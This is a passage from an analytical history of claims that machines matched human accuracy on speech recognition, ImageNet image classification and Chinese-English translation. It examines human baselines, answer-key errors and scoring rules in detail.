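Makhoul and Schwartz had good reason for optimism, because word error rates had fallen more than fivefold in a decade through several separate improvements. Modelling each sound differently depending on its neighbours halved the error rate, and so did adding measurements of how the spectrum was changing. Modelling the effects of one word on the next removed about 20% of errors, and better estimation of the probabilities another 20%. If these gains multiply, they leave 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the original errors, roughly a sixfold reduction. At a fivefold reduction per decade, a tenfold gap would close in about 14 years.

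Levinson (1995), in *Speech Recognition Technology*, argued that the trend did not predict future progress. He cited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's "first-step fallacy", illustrated by someone who climbs a tree to reach the moon and makes steady progress until the top of the tree. He also compared the field to astronomy before Newton. By adding more and more circles to their model, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could predict the planets' positions better than early sun-centred models did, but their model was wrong and could not explain what moved the planets. Levinson thought recognisers could likewise get better at turning sound into words without getting any closer to conveying meaning, which is the purpose of speech. He wanted researchers to make meaning the central problem, and expected accurate transcription to follow.

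Levinson admitted that his was a minority opinion and that the majority might be right. He expected progress to be painfully slow at first, with human-level recognition everywhere in 40 to 50 years. His analogy shows that a falling error rate doesn't prove a method can reach human level, but we can't use it to predict where a method will stop improving. His separate claim that meaning had to come first had little evidence behind it. Lippmann's nonsense sentences count against that claim, since listeners transcribed them well when there was no meaning to extract.

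Early results suggested that the gains might not last. Makhoul and Schwartz mention that quadrupling the training data had halved the error rate on Resource Management, possibly because the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. On newspaper sentences, doubling the data had not significantly reduced the error rate.

### The flat line

The writer Robert Fortner argued in *Rest in Peas* (May 2010) that speech recognition accuracy had stopped rising in 2001 at about 80%, against as much as 98% for people, and that more data and computing power had made no difference. He reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had checked again in 2006 and found no change. He thought this was because the sound alone doesn't carry enough information ("recognize speech" can sound just like "wreck a nice beach") and statistics about word sequences can't supply the rest.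 He concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end, and that DARPA and NIST had quietly given up on recognizing conversational speech.

The programmer Jeff Atwood repeated the argument to a large audience in *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* (2010), but he included an anecdote that points the other way. In 2004 Mike Bliss read a poem of about 60 words to his computer, which got roughly a quarter of them wrong. In 2008, after five minutes of training on his voice, the software missed two words. This is only one speaker, and the voice training may have helped a lot, but one wouldn't expect such a gain if the technology had stopped improving in 2001. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* objected that Fortner had overlooked the spread of voice search on mobile phones, but that objection concerns usefulness and doesn't address the claim about accuracy.

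Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, gave a fuller reply in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He called accuracy figures meaningless without a well-defined context, since recognisers tuned to a narrow task could reach the high 90s. Fortner acknowledged that recognisers handled narrow tasks well, but his graph came from NIST's history of benchmark tests, which covers many kinds of speech. A version of the chart, *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, includes read, spontaneous, broadcast and conversational speech, some of it with noise or varied microphones. A single accuracy curve through these results reflects both how much the systems improved and which tests were chosen. The 80% figure is roughly the accuracy systems reached on telephone conversation, one of the hardest tasks.

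Pieraccini also disputed the story about funding. He wrote that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, DARPA moved its money to a large programme for interpreting foreign-language speech and text because its interest had changed, whether or not the old research was stuck.

Fortner wrote that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002, which leaves out two years of apparent progress. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on English telephone conversation in 2003 and autumn 2004, after which the series covered only meetings, up to 2009. In 2002 DARPA had begun a programme called EARS to cut the error rate on conversation fivefold in five years. Starting from 25–30%, the programme needed to reach about 13–16% after two years to stay on schedule. A commenter on the technology forum Slashdot, in *Re:Too much too soon, or tackling wrong problem?*, gives the best error rate in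 the 2004 EARS evaluation as 15.2%. If the recordings were about equally difficult, which is uncertain, EARS was more or less on target when DARPA ended it. The commenter adds that without the programme it was hard to know the current state of the art.

So the error rate was probably falling quickly during the first part of the supposed plateau, and hardly anyone published comparable measurements during the rest. Even so, progress may well have slowed after 2004. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) puts the error rate on Switchboard "just a few years ago" at 14%, not much below the 2004 figure of 15.2%. This is weak evidence, because the two figures may come from different recordings.

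### A new acoustic model

A recogniser's acoustic model scores how well each hidden Markov model state matches each slice of sound. By the 2000s it was usually a Gaussian mixture, which uses a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves to describe the spectra a state tends to produce. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the mixtures with a deep neural network but kept the hidden Markov models.

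The substitution takes a little algebra. For a slice of sound x and a state s, the recogniser needs p(x | s), the probability that the state would produce that sound. A Gaussian mixture supplies this directly. A neural network that classifies sounds supplies the reverse, p(s | x), the probability that the sound came from that state. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x | s) = p(s | x) p(x) / p(s).

The term p(x) is the same for every state, so the recogniser can leave it out when comparing states. The recogniser divides the network's output by p(s), the state's frequency in the training data, and passes the result to the same search as before.

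Seide and colleagues trained the network to distinguish states that depend on the neighbouring sounds, the refinement that had halved error rates in the 1980s. They also used pre-training, which gives the layers of a deep network sensible starting values before the main training. On telephone calls from NIST's 2003 evaluation, the word error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5% with the network. The Gaussian mixtures were a strong baseline, since they had also been trained to separate right answers from wrong ones.

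Seide and colleagues were comparing acoustic models in a simple setting, with one pass through the recording and no adjustment to the speaker, so the similarity between their 27.4% and the 25–30% of 2002 does not show that nothing had improved in nine years. By contrast, the 2004 system with the 15.2% error rate could take up to ten hours to process each hour of speech. The evidence for the new method is the difference between 27.4% and 18.5% under the same conditions. According to Saon and colleagues, later systems lowered the Switchboard error rate from 14% to 8.0%, 6.6% and then 5.8% by 2017.

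Neural acoustic models date back to at least the early 1990s, when Makhoul and Schwartz described networks doing the same job inside hidden Markov models. The networks made 10 to 20% fewer errors but required a lot of computation to train. At the time they looked like another modest improvement, similar in size to better smoothing of the probabilities. Nobody could have predicted from those results that deeper networks would later restart progress on conversational speech.

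### What the plateau could and could not show

A floor at 15 or 20% was never plausible, because people could transcribe the same kind of recording with far fewer errors. Listeners draw on a lifetime of language, but that knowledge is part of their method, not the recording, so their success shows that the recording contains enough information. Even if the human error rate for telephone conversation was twice the disputed 4%, the Bayes error could not have been above 8%. Fortner's own figure of 98% accuracy for people undermines his argument that the sound was not enough, even with statistical analysis of vast amounts of text.

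He might have answered that people understand what they hear and statistical systems do not, which was also Levinson's view. The plateau would then be a limit of the method. He was probably right that Gaussian mixtures had little room left to improve. But the networks that replaced them were also statistical, and Seide and colleagues changed the component that identifies sounds and did not try to extract meaning. Lippmann had identified that component as one of the weaknesses in 1997 by comparing people and machines on carefully chosen material. The benchmark curve could not have revealed it.

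Levinson was right that the next large gain would need more than further tuning of the same models, and the majority at the colloquium were right that the improved systems would resemble the old ones, at least up to 2011. A decade of flat error rates would be good evidence of a floor only if several quite different methods stalled at about the same error rate on the same recordings, and careful human listeners did no better. In 2010 the tests had mostly stopped, careful listeners did much better, and nearly all the leading systems relied on the same kind of acoustic model.

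## The human parity claim for conversational speech, 2016 to 2021

A Microsoft team announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) that its system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. The word error rate was 5.9% for people and 5.8% for the system on one half of a standard test, and 11.3% and 11.0% on the other. The next year, IBM researchers had people transcribe the same recordings again, measured human error rates of 5.1% and 6.8% on the two halves, and concluded that machines had not reached parity.

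The recordings come from an evaluation that NIST ran in March 2000. Half are Switchboard calls, in which strangers discuss a set topic. The other half are CallHome calls, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, sometimes with several people sharing one end of the line. Each half has between 21,000 and 22,000 words. NIST (2000) reported that the best single system in the original evaluation had an error rate of 25.4% over both halves. Microsoft's average on the same recordings was about 8.4%, a third of that.

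### An ordinary week's work

Microsoft pays a commercial vendor to transcribe dozens of hours of speech every week. One transcriber writes a first version from scratch, and a second listens again and corrects it. Xiong and colleagues added the test recordings to one week's batch without comment. They wanted the error rate of professionals doing their normal job and did not try to find the lowest rate people could achieve.

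The vendor's transcribers and the machine received the same short clips, each a sentence or less from one end of the line. This made the speakers easier to tell apart, but neither the transcribers nor the machine had the surrounding conversation, including what the other person had just said.

Microsoft's system combined many neural networks. The best single acoustic model that Xiong and colleagues built had error rates of 6.4% on Switchboard and 12.2% on CallHome, so only the combination matched the transcribers. The margins were still tiny, about 20 words on Switchboard and 65 on CallHome. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), both members of the Microsoft team, found no statistically significant difference between the human and machine transcripts. For the journal version, the team changed the title to *Toward Human Parity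 in Conversational Speech Recognition* and concluded more cautiously that machines were "approximating human parity" when they had enough training data of the right kind.

### Three transcribers and a checker

At IBM, Saon and colleagues thought 5.9% looked high for Switchboard, since Lippmann had reported 4% for telephone conversation in 1997. They commissioned a new measurement from the transcription company Appen. Three transcribers and a senior checker were chosen for the quality of their past work, and they first studied the conventions behind the answer key. Transcribing each minute of speech took an estimated 12 to 14 minutes and three or four listenings in the first pass. The checker then spent up to two more minutes on it and listened once or twice more.

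| | Switchboard, before checking | Switchboard, after checking | CallHome, before checking | CallHome, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Transcriber 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |

IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome. On Switchboard, it did slightly better than Transcriber 1 after checking and slightly worse than the other two. On CallHome, all three transcribers beat it easily, even before their work was checked. Saon and colleagues called parity attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. If they had used Microsoft's human error rates, they could have reported that their system was better than people on both.

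### Why the human figures differ

IBM's headline human error rates, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, both come from Transcriber 2. As Stolcke and Droppo point out, IBM chose this person's transcripts because they had the lowest error rate on the test. An and colleagues selected their record MNIST ensemble in much the same way, but from thousands of combinations. IBM had only three transcribers to choose from, so the selection had a small effect here. The three checked transcripts average 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome.

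Checking accounts for most of the remaining difference on Switchboard. IBM's transcribers averaged 5.7% before checking, only slightly better than the 5.9% of Microsoft's vendor, and the senior checker reduced the average to 5.3%. But on CallHome, IBM's transcribers averaged 7.9% before checking, against 11.3% for the vendor. Neither checking nor choosing the best transcriber can explain this gap of more than three points, because it existed before either step.

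Much of that gap consists of missing words. Xiong and colleagues gave this breakdown of the errors on Microsoft's side, as shares of the words in the reference transcript.

| | Switchboard, people | Switchboard, machine | CallHome, people | CallHome, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 2.6% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Deleted | 2.7% | 1.8% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Inserted | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

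On CallHome, the vendor's transcribers left out twice as many words as the machine but wrote wrong words much less often. If they had left out only as many words as the machine and made the same other errors, their error rate would have been 8.1%, and nobody would have claimed parity on that half of the test. They mostly left out short words, including "I" 73 times, "and" 59 times and "it" 48 times. IBM's best transcriber left out these words 20, 18 and 15 times. Saon and colleagues also attribute the difference between the vendor's 11.3% error rate and their best transcriber's 6.8% to omissions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that transcribers leave words out because professionals have to work fast, or because people prefer to write nothing when unsure.

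*Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) later examined the Microsoft transcripts by type of word. On CallHome, people missed more than 13% of conversational words such as "um", "uh-huh" and "well". The machine missed far fewer of these, but it was 80% more likely than people to mistake a content word, such as a noun or main verb, that carries the substance of a sentence. Word error rate counts both kinds of error equally, but most readers would rather lose an "um" than a noun, so the near-equal totals on CallHome make the machine look better than it is.

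Stolcke and Droppo learned from the IBM team that its transcribers also had more context, because they could listen to the whole conversation. This would have helped them get used to a speaker's style and recognise unfamiliar words, though not always. One CallHome family used a word that the answer key spells "bentsy", apparently a name, and IBM's best transcriber wrote "benji" ten times. No one measured the effects of context and care separately, so it's unknown how much each contributed to the three points.

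A clip and a whole conversation are different inputs and may well have different lowest possible error rates, so both human baselines can be sound. Microsoft's is more useful to a company deciding whether to replace its transcription vendor, because it describes the work the vendor delivers. IBM's is better evidence of how much information the recordings contain, although it isn't a lower limit on error either. Stolcke and Droppo expected that more transcribers, or transcribers who could discuss their disagreements, would do better still, and they asked how much human effort a baseline should allow.

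### How far careful transcribers agree

Little evidence supported the 4% figure that had made IBM suspicious, though researchers had cited it for two decades as the human error rate on conversational speech. Xiong and colleagues looked up its source and found that Lippmann had credited it to a "personal communication". Stolcke and Droppo note that he gave no further data.

Better evidence came from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which publishes these collections. The LDC had several people transcribe the same telephone calls from NIST's 2003 evaluation. *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency* (Glenn, Strassel and colleagues, 2010) describes its transcription work. According to the review in *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019), very careful transcribers differed from one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words,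 and quick transcribers on 9.6%. Of the careful transcribers' disagreements, 95% were "judgment calls" about contractions, rapid or unclear speech, and places where the speaker stumbled.

Zayats and colleagues also compared two transcriptions of a large part of the Switchboard collection, about 1.3 million words, one a careful correction of the other. They differed on about 5% of the words. Transcribers were especially likely to miss words where speakers repeated or corrected themselves. If someone says "I I I", for instance, a transcriber may notice the repetition but not count the words, and write "I I".

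These findings make IBM's 5.1% hard to interpret as a rate of human mistakes. The reference transcript is also human work, and two careful people can differ on more than 4% of the words without either clearly mishearing anything. The LDC used different recordings, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but most of the errors counted against IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard could have been disagreements with the people who wrote the reference transcript.

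Disagreement of this kind limits how low the measured error rate can go if it is in the test data, but not necessarily if it is in the training data. Microsoft's system learned mostly from transcripts made by quick transcribers, yet its error rate on Switchboard was far below 9.6%. Over 2,000 hours of speech, random slips largely cancel out because the network learns what transcribers usually write for a given sound.

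Consistent faults in the training data do not cancel out. The machine's most common substitution was to write an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" for a hesitation such as "uh" or "um". It did this 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while people did it four and five times. In conversation, "uh" signals that the speaker wants to go on, and "uh-huh" invites the other person to go on. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the two were mixed up in the quick transcripts used for training. The confusion added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, but it could matter a good deal in a machine that has to take part in the conversation.

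### Voices the machine had heard before

Saon and colleagues raised a separate objection to the Switchboard half of the test. Thirty-six of its 40 speakers also appear in the standard training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. A network can memorise how particular people talk, so its error rate on those speakers may be misleadingly low.

Stolcke and Droppo checked this on Microsoft's transcripts. The machine's error rate was higher on the four new speakers, at 7.5% against 5.9% for the others. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, showed nearly the same relative increase, with 7.7% on the new speakers against 6.0% on the others. The new speakers were apparently harder to understand. Stolcke and Droppo concluded that the overlap had no major effect.

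The human results are a sensible control, and they remove any reason to read the machine's 7.5% as a sign of memorised voices. But four speakers are too few to detect a moderate effect. Based on the variation and correlation that Stolcke and Droppo report, the difference between the machine's error rate and the human one has a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points across speakers, so an average over four speakers is uncertain by about 1.3 points. Familiarity with the voices could have lowered the machine's error rate by a whole point without the test detecting it.

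Results on other recordings suggest that something about the Switchboard half favoured machines. IBM's 2017 system had error rates of 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.7% on the NIST tests from 2002, 2003 and 2004, which researchers had hardly used for a decade. *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model* (Tüske, Saon and colleagues, 2020) gives human error rates of 6.0%, 4.5% and 4.7% for the same tests, measured by IBM's method. The machine made between 1.4 and 1.8 times as many errors as people on these recordings, but only 1.1 times as many on the Switchboard half of the 2000 test.

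Familiar voices are one possible reason. Another is years of repeated use of the same test set, as with the official MNIST test digits. The training data was also a poor match for CallHome, where the ratio was 1.5. Only 15 of the nearly 2,000 hours in IBM's training set were CallHome speech, and almost all the rest was conversation between strangers.

### Errors in the same places

If people and machines make more errors on the same recordings, the difficulty may lie in the recordings themselves. Stolcke and Droppo compared human and machine error rates for each speaker and found a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. A correlation of 1 would mean the rates rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. Two of the CallHome outliers were people who had briefly joined a call at one end of the line. The machine, which treated each end as a single speaker,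 got 37.5% and 64.7% of their words wrong. Without those two people, the CallHome correlation rises to 0.80.

Bad lines, mumbling and strong accents would all produce this correlation. So would a faulty answer key, because a wrong word in the key counts against both the person and the machine. The correlation would be expected near an error floor, but it is equally compatible with the person and the machine making errors on the same difficult speech while both still have plenty of room to improve.

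Stolcke and Droppo also ran a guessing game with visitors to a speech-processing conference in New Orleans in 2017. Players saw the reference transcript of a clip beside a human and a machine transcription, with the errors highlighted, and had to say which of the two was human. They were right in 188 of 353 rounds, or 53%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. Most players had some background in the field, and Stolcke and Droppo had even told them about the "uh" and "uh-huh" confusion.

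The game shows that machine errors, unlike those of earlier recognisers, no longer looked like obvious nonsense. It is only limited evidence that machine and human errors were similar, because the sound did not work, so players could not hear the recordings, and they judged one short clip at a time. Mansfield and colleagues found a clear tendency over 20,000 words for people to leave words out and machines to put wrong ones in, but a single clip seldom has enough errors to reveal it.

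### The limit of the benchmark

*Is AI at human parity yet?* (Beaver, 2022) reports that Microsoft cut its Switchboard error rate to 5.1% later in 2017, matching IBM's best transcriber. It adds that Microsoft's speech group acknowledged, when presenting its work, that parity on one benchmark was not parity everywhere. IBM lowered the record to 4.7% in 2020. In 2021, *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, by Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, reported 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, where 6.8% equals the best human result. The paper described this as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark".

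| Test | People, by IBM's method | IBM machine, 2017 | IBM machine, 2020 | IBM machine, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard half, 2000 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| CallHome half, 2000 | 6.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| NIST test, 2002 | 6.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| NIST test, 2003 | 4.5% | 8.0% | 6.4% and 8.2% (two parts) | 5.9% and 7.2% (two parts) |
| NIST test, 2004 | 4.7% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 5.2% |

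The machine matched or beat people only on the two halves of the 2000 test. IBM had used those recordings to tune the decoder, which uses the scores of several models to choose a sequence of words. The machine was slightly behind people on the 2002 and 2004 tests and well behind on the 2003 test. One part of a 2001 test had an error rate of 9.0%. Tüske and colleagues attribute the machine's better result on Switchboard to the tuning, to the familiar speakers, and possibly to IBM having overestimated the human error rate in 2017.

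The falling error rates on the 2002 to 2004 tests are the best evidence in the table that the technology had improved, because IBM's developers did not tune on those recordings. The error rate on the 2004 test fell by a third in four years.

Much of the limit came from the scoring. Mansfield and colleagues had already found that the results were sensitive to it when they rescored Microsoft's transcripts. They got error rates of 7.0% and 14.0% for people and 6.9% and 12.9% for the machine, and could not reproduce the published figures because Microsoft had not described in detail how it cleaned up the text. One likely cause of the difference is that they counted a contraction such as "I'm" as one word. Stolcke and Droppo admit that they adjusted the human transcripts partly by trial and error, in a way that favoured the people.

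Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) then checked and corrected the Switchboard answer key in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*. They hired a professional linguist, who listened to the recordings again and could consult four human transcriptions but no machine output. Most of the corrections reversed changes made by a small program that came with the test. The program had expanded every contraction in the key, changing "I'm" to "I am", so a system's mistake on one contraction could count as two errors.

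IBM shared the output of its 2021 system, and Faria and colleagues scored it in stages. Under the original key and rules, its error rate was 4.63%. Updated rules for matching variant spellings lowered the rate to 4.39%, and the corrected key lowered it to 2.72%. Further changes, mainly to stop penalising systems over hesitations and "uh-huh", brought it to 2.30%. The system's output was the same throughout, so about half of its apparent errors came from the key and the scoring rules, and the measured error rate could fall well below the 4.3% record that had seemed close to the limit.

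Faria and colleagues also bought human transcripts from commercial services. Under the corrected scoring, the two best services had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84%, about twice that of IBM's system. The comparison slightly favored IBM's system, which received recordings already cut into utterances to match the answer key. Pre-cutting the recordings lowered the error rates of the study's five other systems by between almost zero and 1.3 percentage points, which would not be enough to close the gap. Omitted words account for part of the human error rate, as they did in Microsoft's experiment. Among the words the two services wrote down, 2.5% and 2.7% were wrong, compared with 1.9% for IBM's system.

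On this test, a research system had clearly overtaken the kind of transcription that companies buy, which was the standard Microsoft had set in 2016. It is less certain that the system had also overtaken the most careful listeners. IBM's Transcriber 2 had an error rate of 5.1% under the old key, and some of those errors would presumably disappear under the new one, as they did for every machine, but Faria and colleagues did not rescore those transcripts.

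## Human parity claims for images, translation and reading, 2015 to 2025

The 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet comes from one person who labelled 1,500 photographs. Several systems beat it in 2015. Claims of human parity in translation and reading comprehension followed in 2018. As with Switchboard, most of the later argument was about which people the systems had beaten and how good the answer keys were.

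### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

In the ImageNet contest, systems sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds. Each photograph has one official label. The usual measure in the contest's early years was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a system's five guesses matched the label.

The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), describes how two people took the same test on a web page that showed 13 example pictures for each category. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1%. The second practised on 100 and labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images that the first person labelled. When AI Impacts gave the task to five people with no training, their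 error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The winning system of 2012 had an error rate of 15.3%, which was already below that median.

The first annotator made about 76 errors. Of these, 28 came from confusing closely related categories, such as similar animals, and 18 from not thinking of the right category. More practice would presumably have prevented many of these. GoogLeNet confused closely related categories only seven times, but it missed 22 small or thin objects, which the annotator never did. Both annotators labelled 204 of the same images, and only five (2.4%) were wrong for both. That figure is too low to use as a human error rate, because the two had up to ten guesses between them, but it shows that they seldom got the same image wrong.

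In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper from a Microsoft team, reported a 4.94% error rate for six neural networks used together on all 100,000 test images. A Google system reached 4.8% the same month. Microsoft's error rate was 0.16 percentage points lower than the annotator's, a difference of two or three photographs in 1,500, while the margin of error on the human figure was about 1.1 points either way. The result therefore did not establish that the system was better than that one annotator, let alone people in general. Microsoft nevertheless announced that its system had eclipsed people's ability to classify the objects in the challenge. The paper described the result as the first published one to surpass humans on this challenge. However, it said that machine vision was not better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

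### Five people retake the test

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison with more people and a better answer key. About a fifth of the photographs show something from more than one category. A picture of a desk may also contain a laptop, a mouse and a coffee mug, but the official label names only one of them. Allowing five guesses makes up for this, but it also lets a system that can't tell ImageNet's five categories of turtle apart name all five and always be right. Shankar and colleagues allowed one guess and accepted any valid label. To find the valid labels, three of them spent three months checking 182,597 predictions that 72 systems had made on about 40,000 images.

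Five of the researchers then took the test. They trained on separate images, wrote a guide to the confusing categories, and could look at 100 examples of each category as they worked. They labelled 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer collection that other researchers had gathered by nearly the same procedure. The typical labeller spent 36 hours on the 2,000 images.

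| Error rate | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 4.5% | 10.4% | 5.0% | 10.9% |
| Labeller A | 8.1% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Labeller B | 5.3% | 6.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Labeller C | 3.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Labeller D | 4.3% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Labeller E | 2.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Three of the five human labellers beat the best system on ImageNet, two of them only narrowly. All five beat it on inanimate objects, which make up 590 of the 1,000 categories. They did less well on animals, and all five mislabelled the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Machines would have been further behind in a contest with fewer dog breeds, so the date they reached parity depends partly on how the organisers chose the categories.

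The machines did worse on ImageNetV2 (second column) than on ImageNet (first column). The two datasets are so similar that no labeller's error rate changed by more than a percentage point, but the best system's more than doubled.

By this scoring, systems from early 2015 had error rates 3 to 9 percentage points higher than those of the five labellers, so that year's claims of human parity were premature. The design favoured people in one respect, because the labellers wrote the guide that defined the categories and reviewed the final answer key. Their precautions included hiding their own answers during the review and mixing in machine predictions. Labellers A, B and C, who had helped to build the key, did not look at the images for six months before training. Labeller E, who had the lowest error rate on ImageNet, had never seen the test images before.

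### A key worse than the systems

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 images in ImageNet's publicly labelled validation set, which researchers were using to grade systems. They collected suggested labels from several systems and had five online workers judge each suggestion. The original labels had an error rate of 10.0% when scored against the new ones. Two systems had error rates of about 9.5%, so their answers matched people's considered judgements more often than the original labels did.

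As on MNIST, systems can score higher against a faulty answer key by learning the labellers' habits. Photographs in the "desktop computer" category nearly always show a monitor, and most also show a keyboard and a desk. A system that picked at random among the valid labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but two of the systems matched it 71% of the time. They had evidently learned which object the labelling procedure tended to favour, which helps only on the benchmark. This may be why gains on the old labels became a weaker sign of gains on the new ones. Each percentage point gained on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the systems, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

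Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) did the most thorough relabelling so far in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, training their own annotators and letting them consult AI models' predictions. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that contain nothing from the 1,000 categories. With those photographs excluded, EVA-02, a strong system trained on ImageNet, had an error rate of 8.7% under the old labels and 8.6% under the new ones. The error rate of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, fell from 27.5% to 22.4%. The most likely explanation is that EVA-02 had learned to reproduce some of the old mistakes, so it lost about as many points from the corrections as it gained. Wrong labels can therefore distort comparisons between machines as well as between machines and people.

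Label errors are a bigger problem in harder tests built from images that systems fail on, because a correct answer to a mislabelled image is scored as a failure. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test of this type, have a wrong label.

### How bad the remaining mistakes were

By 2022 the best systems had error rates of around 10% on the official labels and were barely improving. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examines all 676 apparent mistakes that one such system, ViT-3B, made on the images for which Shankar and colleagues had collected multiple labels. Those mistakes gave it an error rate of 3.7%. A panel of five researchers discussed the difficult cases. They confirmed one prediction of "taxi" by identifying a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis in that city look like. In 298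 cases, or 44%, they decided that the system was right, the image was unclear, or the label was at fault. That left 378 mistakes and an error rate of 2.1%.

The panel then sorted the 378 mistakes by severity, counting a mistake as major if a person who understood the categories would find it obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. About 41% were major, which is roughly 0.9% of all the images. In most of the rest, the system confused similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog. A second system, Greedy Soups, had an error rate of 9.1% on the official labels but 1.4% after the same review, and 36% of its remaining mistakes were major. Most of the apparent floor therefore came from the official labels and the one-label rule.

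Vasudevan and colleagues also rescored Labeller E's answers from 2020 on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Error rate | All categories | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Greedy Soups | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Labeller E | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.0% |

These are 22, 14 and 26 errors. By the paired test that Yadav and Bottou used for MNIST, the 12-error gap between Greedy Soups and Labeller E is statistically significant, however many errors the two share. ViT-3B's four-error lead over Labeller E would be significant only if Labeller E had also made nearly all of ViT-3B's mistakes, which is unlikely because people and machines make such different mistakes. On objects, Labeller E was ahead of Greedy Soups by about one photograph, which is no real difference.

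The review may have missed some machine errors because the panel looked only at images that a system had apparently got wrong. If a system agreed with a faulty label, its answer still counted as correct. Even with some allowance for this, machines had probably overtaken the best measured person on average by 2022, seven years after the first announcement. They still made mistakes that almost nobody would make, but many of these were avoidable. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four leading systems had made major mistakes, and another system from the same year got 42 of them right.

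### A tie between translators, one sentence at a time

Translation has no simple error rate, because a sentence can have many correct translations. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, therefore asked bilingual online workers to score from 0 to 100 how accurately each English sentence conveyed the meaning of the Chinese one. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations. This is a weak standard, because a small test or careless raters can hide a real difference. Hassan and colleagues guarded against this by collecting at least 1,827 scores for each set of translations and including deliberately spoiled sentences to catch inattentive raters.

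| Translations | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best combination of systems | 69.0 |
| New human translations, made from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Best system from the 2017 competition | 62.3 |
| Human translations supplied with the 2017 test | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google's public translation service | 54.1 |

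The sentences came from the 2017 news test of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. The two sets of purely human translations differ by 6.4 points. To its credit, Microsoft used the better set. With the set that came with the test, it could have claimed to be far ahead of people. Hassan and colleagues also stated that parity did not mean error-free translation, and that their result might not carry over to other languages or kinds of text.

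However, the raters may not have been sensitive enough to differences in quality. Hassan and colleagues ran the comparison six times, three times on one sample of sentences and once each on three others. In four of the six rounds, the raters found no significant difference between Microsoft's systems and the corrected Google output. The pooled scores for the first sample did show a significant difference, so a single round could evidently miss a real one.

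Two groups reexamined Microsoft's published translations later in 2018. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to choose between human and machine translations. When the professionals saw single sentences, they preferred the human translations for fluency but had no significant preference for accuracy. When they saw whole documents, they preferred the human translations for accuracy too. Many translation errors are invisible in a single sentence. Chinese often leaves out the subject, for instance, so "she" and "he" may both be acceptable until the reader knows who the previous sentence was about. A system that translates each sentence separately may also give the same company two different names.

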